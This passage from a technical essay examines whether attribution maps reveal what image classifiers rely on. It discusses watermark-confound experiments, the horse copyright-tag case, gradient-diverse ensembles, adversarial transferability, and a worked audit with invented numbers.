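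The confirmation step is essential because a network can ignore a planted cue. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block, with one colour per class, to a share of the training images, and trains a classifier at each share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. The difference between a classifier's accuracy with and without the block measures how much it relies on the block, and the attributions can be compared with this measure.

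In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) report the most troubling result for map comparisons. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each class did, so the watermark gave no clue to the class. The third version had no watermarks. The table gives the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat.

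| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | No watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded images used the watermark, since they did much worse once it stopped predicting the class. The balanced networks did equally well on all three tests. An attribution method that reveals which inputs a network relies on should distinguish the two groups.

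None of the five methods usefully distinguished networks trained on confounded images from those trained on balanced ones. In watermarked photographs, the watermarked area received roughly twice the average attribution, whichever images the network had trained on. Whether the training images were confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in this figure. For all three groups together, the presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67%, with the highest percentage for ε-LRP. When Clark and colleagues reversed the brightness scale, so that bright pixels had low values, ε-LRP gave the area a smaller share of the attribution with the watermark than without it, as one would expect from a method that multiplies by the input.

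A second experiment used the brightness of the whole image as the cue for telling animals from vehicles. Networks trained on the confounded version scored 0.97 on similar images and 0.64 on balanced ones, so they depended on the cue even more strongly. Their maps again barely differed from those of the other networks.

Clark and colleagues conclude that such maps mostly reflect what stands out in the test image. Part of the result may instead reflect a real dependence on the watermarked pixels. A balanced network may need those pixels to work out what lies under the watermark, and networks that had never seen a watermark did somewhat worse when one appeared. The team also took absolute values, which removed any indication that the watermark counted as evidence for "dog". But even on this reading, someone comparing absolute maps would miss that only one of two networks treats the watermark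 as a clue.

These benchmarks evaluate one network's maps at a time, but testing a similarity score requires pairs of networks. One could train ten networks to use one cue and ten to use another, which gives 90 pairs that share a cue and 100 that don't. The probe images should contain both cues, and editing the cues should confirm that each network uses the one it was trained on. The score works if pairs that share a cue nearly always score higher than pairs that don't. Varying the architecture within each group would show whether the score depends on the cue or the architecture.

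### Why the horse comparison was convincing

Clark and colleagues' experiment challenges the best-known success of attribution maps, the discovery that a Fisher-vector classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag. If watermarks attract attribution in any network, a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the classifier relies on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues also weakened the original comparison by using different propagation rules for the two models. For the Fisher model they used the epsilon rule, then spread each patch's score evenly over its pixels. For the deep network they used the αβ rule with α = 2, which Sixt and colleagues later found can give maps that hardly depend on the upper layers. The deep network was also pretrained on ImageNet before it was trained on PASCAL VOC, so the models differed in training as well as design.

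Other evidence made up for this. Bach and colleagues had first tested the Fisher maps against random orderings. They also averaged each model's maps over a sample of 47 to 177 photographs per class. The Fisher model's average map for "horse" was concentrated in the bottom-left corner, so the result for the original photograph wasn't a fluke.

The edits then tested the claim without using a map. Clumsy editing could explain why a classifier stops labeling a photograph "horse" when the tag is cut out, but it is unlikely to make the classifier label a car "horse" when the tag is pasted in. The deep network served as a control, because its answer stayed the same when the tag was removed. A horse photograph without a copyright tag is also an ordinary photograph, so the problem of unnatural inputs hardly arises.

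Clark and colleagues' results undermine the idea that the map alone was enough to reach this conclusion, but they don't undermine the conclusion itself, because it is based on the outputs.

A summary score might not have revealed the tag. Bach and colleagues also divided the average positive relevance outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. For horses this ratio was 0.40 for the Fisher model and 0.28 for the deep network, and seven other classes had higher Fisher ratios. A tag is a small part of the background, so averaging dilutes its relevance. For boats the Fisher ratio was 1.08, compared with 0.28 for the deep network, because the Fisher model relied on water. It classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane, while the deep network's map still showed evidence for a boat along the wreck's outline.

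The deep network also used a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its attribution maps into clusters and found that it recognised some aeroplanes by the padding at the edge of the picture. Padding makes a photograph square by repeating its border pixels, which in aeroplane photographs are usually plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The tag edits had shown only that the network did not use the tag.

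Editing by hand also requires a cue that people can see. Networks can classify sex and race from brain scans using features that clinicians can't reliably identify. For such cases, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) turns attribution maps into rankings and uses correlations between the rankings to locate candidate shortcut regions. Those regions then need a removal test, like any others.

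### Training networks to have different gradients

The tests so far change the input and leave the networks alone. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, changed the similarity of the maps instead. They trained several networks together on the same task and penalised them for having similar gradients:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \text{(prediction loss of network } m) + \lambda \sum_{\ell \neq m} \mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2(\nabla f_m(x), \nabla f_\ell(x))\big].$$

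The penalty is zero when the gradients are perpendicular at every training input. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes later work that uses the same squared cosine to train varied models.

Ross and colleagues also give the cosine a useful interpretation. Add a tiny random noise vector $\delta$ to an input, with independent Gaussian entries of variance $\sigma^2$. The outputs change by about $\nabla f \cdot \delta$ and $\nabla g \cdot \delta$. The covariance of these changes is $\sigma^2\, \nabla f \cdot \nabla g$, and their standard deviations are $\sigma\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ and $\sigma\lVert\nabla g\rVert$. Their correlation is therefore

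$$\frac{\sigma^2\, \nabla f \cdot \nabla g}{\sigma\lVert\nabla f\rVert\, \sigma\lVert\nabla g\rVert} = \cos(\nabla f, \nabla g).$$

The cosine of two signed gradients thus measures how far two networks react alike to the same slight noise.

The team compared these networks with ordinary ones trained from different random starts. In one kind of test, the test data resembled the training data. In the other, the team trained the networks on the half of the data closest to the average case and tested them on the other half. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training, then for training with the penalty. AUC is for the networks' combined predictions, and the other two columns compare pairs of networks.

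| Data | AUC | Squared cosine of gradients | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, similar test data | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.9 → 0 | 1.0 → 0.9 |
| Mushrooms, outer half | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.8 → 0 | 0.9 → 0.3 |
| Ionosphere, similar test data | 0.95 → 0.98 | 1.0 → 0 | 0.9 → 0.3 |
| Ionosphere, outer half | 0.87 → 0.96 | 1.0 → 0 | 1.0 → 0.2 |
| Hospital deaths, over a million visits | 0.750 → 0.750 | 0.9 → 0.3 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
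| Hospital deaths, 1,000 training cases | 0.684 → 0.711 | 0.8 → 0 | 0.8 → 0.1 |

Groups of accurate networks for the same task can therefore have perpendicular gradients, so dissimilar maps don't prove that the tasks are different. On mushrooms, the penalty removed the gradient similarity, but the correlation between the networks' errors was still 0.9 on familiar data and fell to 0.3 on the outer half. Networks that look interchangeable on ordinary test data can behave differently when the data change, and the gradients were some indication of this.

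The ordinary hospital networks predicted slightly lower risk when creatinine was high, which puzzled the clinicians because high creatinine is a sign of kidney trouble. With the penalty, one network predicted higher risk instead, and the other main predictors were roughly divided among the networks. The networks could differ in this way because the measurements give overlapping information about the kidneys, and networks can predict well using different ones.

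These were small networks trained on tables of data. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that images bring a complication, because gradients can differ in directions in which real data never vary. If $x_2$ is always 0 in practice, then $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ give identical answers on all real data, although their gradients are perpendicular. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so two image networks could satisfy the penalty and still give the same answers on real photographs. The suggested remedy is to compare only the parts of the gradients that point along realistic changes.

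### The cost of the alternatives

Comparing two networks' predictions on altered inputs requires no attribution maps. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet classifiers this way. They altered each photograph by at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel to fool network A, checked whether it also fooled network B, and then did the same in reverse. The score is the logarithm of the average success rate in the two directions. If A's altered photographs fool B 30% of the time and B's fool A 10% of the time, the score uses the 20% average and doesn't show the difference between the two rates.

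All 69 networks had similar accuracy, between 79% and 83%, and Hwang and colleagues note that recent networks tend to make very similar predictions on unaltered photographs. Their altered photographs still separated the networks into groups, mostly by type of architecture. But each alteration is a faint pattern over the whole picture, so it can reveal a weakness that two networks share without showing whether both rely on the horse.

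The table compares the work per network for typical settings. The swap test runs each network four times per photograph: on the original, with the first network's top pixels removed, with the second network's top pixels removed, and with random pixels removed.

| Comparison | Work per network | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 500 photographs | 500 forward passes | Whether both group the photographs alike | Which pixels matter, and how the output uses the layer |
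| Map similarity, 1,000 photographs | 1,000 backward passes | Where to look for differences | Errors common to both maps |
| Swap test, 1,000 photographs | 1,000 maps and 4,000 forward passes | Whether outputs depend on the same regions | Spare evidence, different use of one region |
| Hand-edited photographs | Two forward passes each, plus the editing | Reliance on one suspected cue | Cues nobody suspects |
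| Transferred attacks, 5,000 photographs | About 250,000 gradient computations | Common weaknesses to tiny changes | Which region matters |

RSA takes the least compute, and it predicted transfer between tasks better than most map scores. But it is unsuitable for judging shared reliance, because two networks with identical hidden layers can compute their answers from different units. The swap test takes a few times as much compute as the map comparison, which is still not much. An auditor who has network A can run half of the test without B's weights by removing A's top pixels and sending the edited photographs to B through its public interface.

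### An audit in invented numbers

Suppose a hospital wants to replace scan classifier A with classifier B, and an auditor has to find out whether B uses the same evidence. All the figures here are invented. The absolute maps have a mean cosine of 0.71, with a floor of 0.64 and a ceiling of 0.75. The rescaled score is

$$\frac{0.71 - 0.64}{0.75 - 0.64} = 0.64,$$

which equals the floor only by coincidence. Taken at face value, B is almost two thirds of the way from an unrelated network to a retrained copy of A. But floor and ceiling are only 0.11 apart, so an error of 0.02 in the raw score would shift the result by 0.18.

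The auditor then removes the pixels that rank in the top 10% in A's maps and records how many percentage points confidence falls. As a control, the auditor does the same with random pixels that are equally clumped.

| | A | B, first case | B, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's top pixels removed | 40 | 35 | 8 |
| Random pixels removed | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Difference | 35 | 30 | 3 |

In the first case, the effect on B is 86% of the effect on A, so the auditor may conclude that both networks rely on the regions that A's maps rank highest, at least on these scans and with this way of filling the holes. B might also rely on something else, such as a hospital's label in the corner, so the auditor has to repeat the test with B's maps before approving B. B might also use the same regions differently, relying on their texture while A relies on their outline. Blurring the texture while leaving the outline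 intact would help the auditor check for this difference.

In the second case, the map score is still 0.64, but removing A's top pixels has an effect of only 3 points on B. If that effect varies between scans with a standard deviation of 30 points, 500 scans give a standard error of about 1.3, so 3 points is barely distinguishable from zero. The auditor can no longer cite the map score as evidence of shared reliance, because the similarity may come from edges or from the many pixels that matter little to either network.

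B could still be using A's regions and switching to redundant evidence when they are removed. Removing B's own top pixels would help test this. If B then loses 40 points and A loses only 8, the two classifiers depend mainly on different regions, and the hospital should evaluate B as a new system. If B again loses only a few points, its maps are poor or its evidence is spread widely, and the auditor should remove both networks' top pixels together before deciding.
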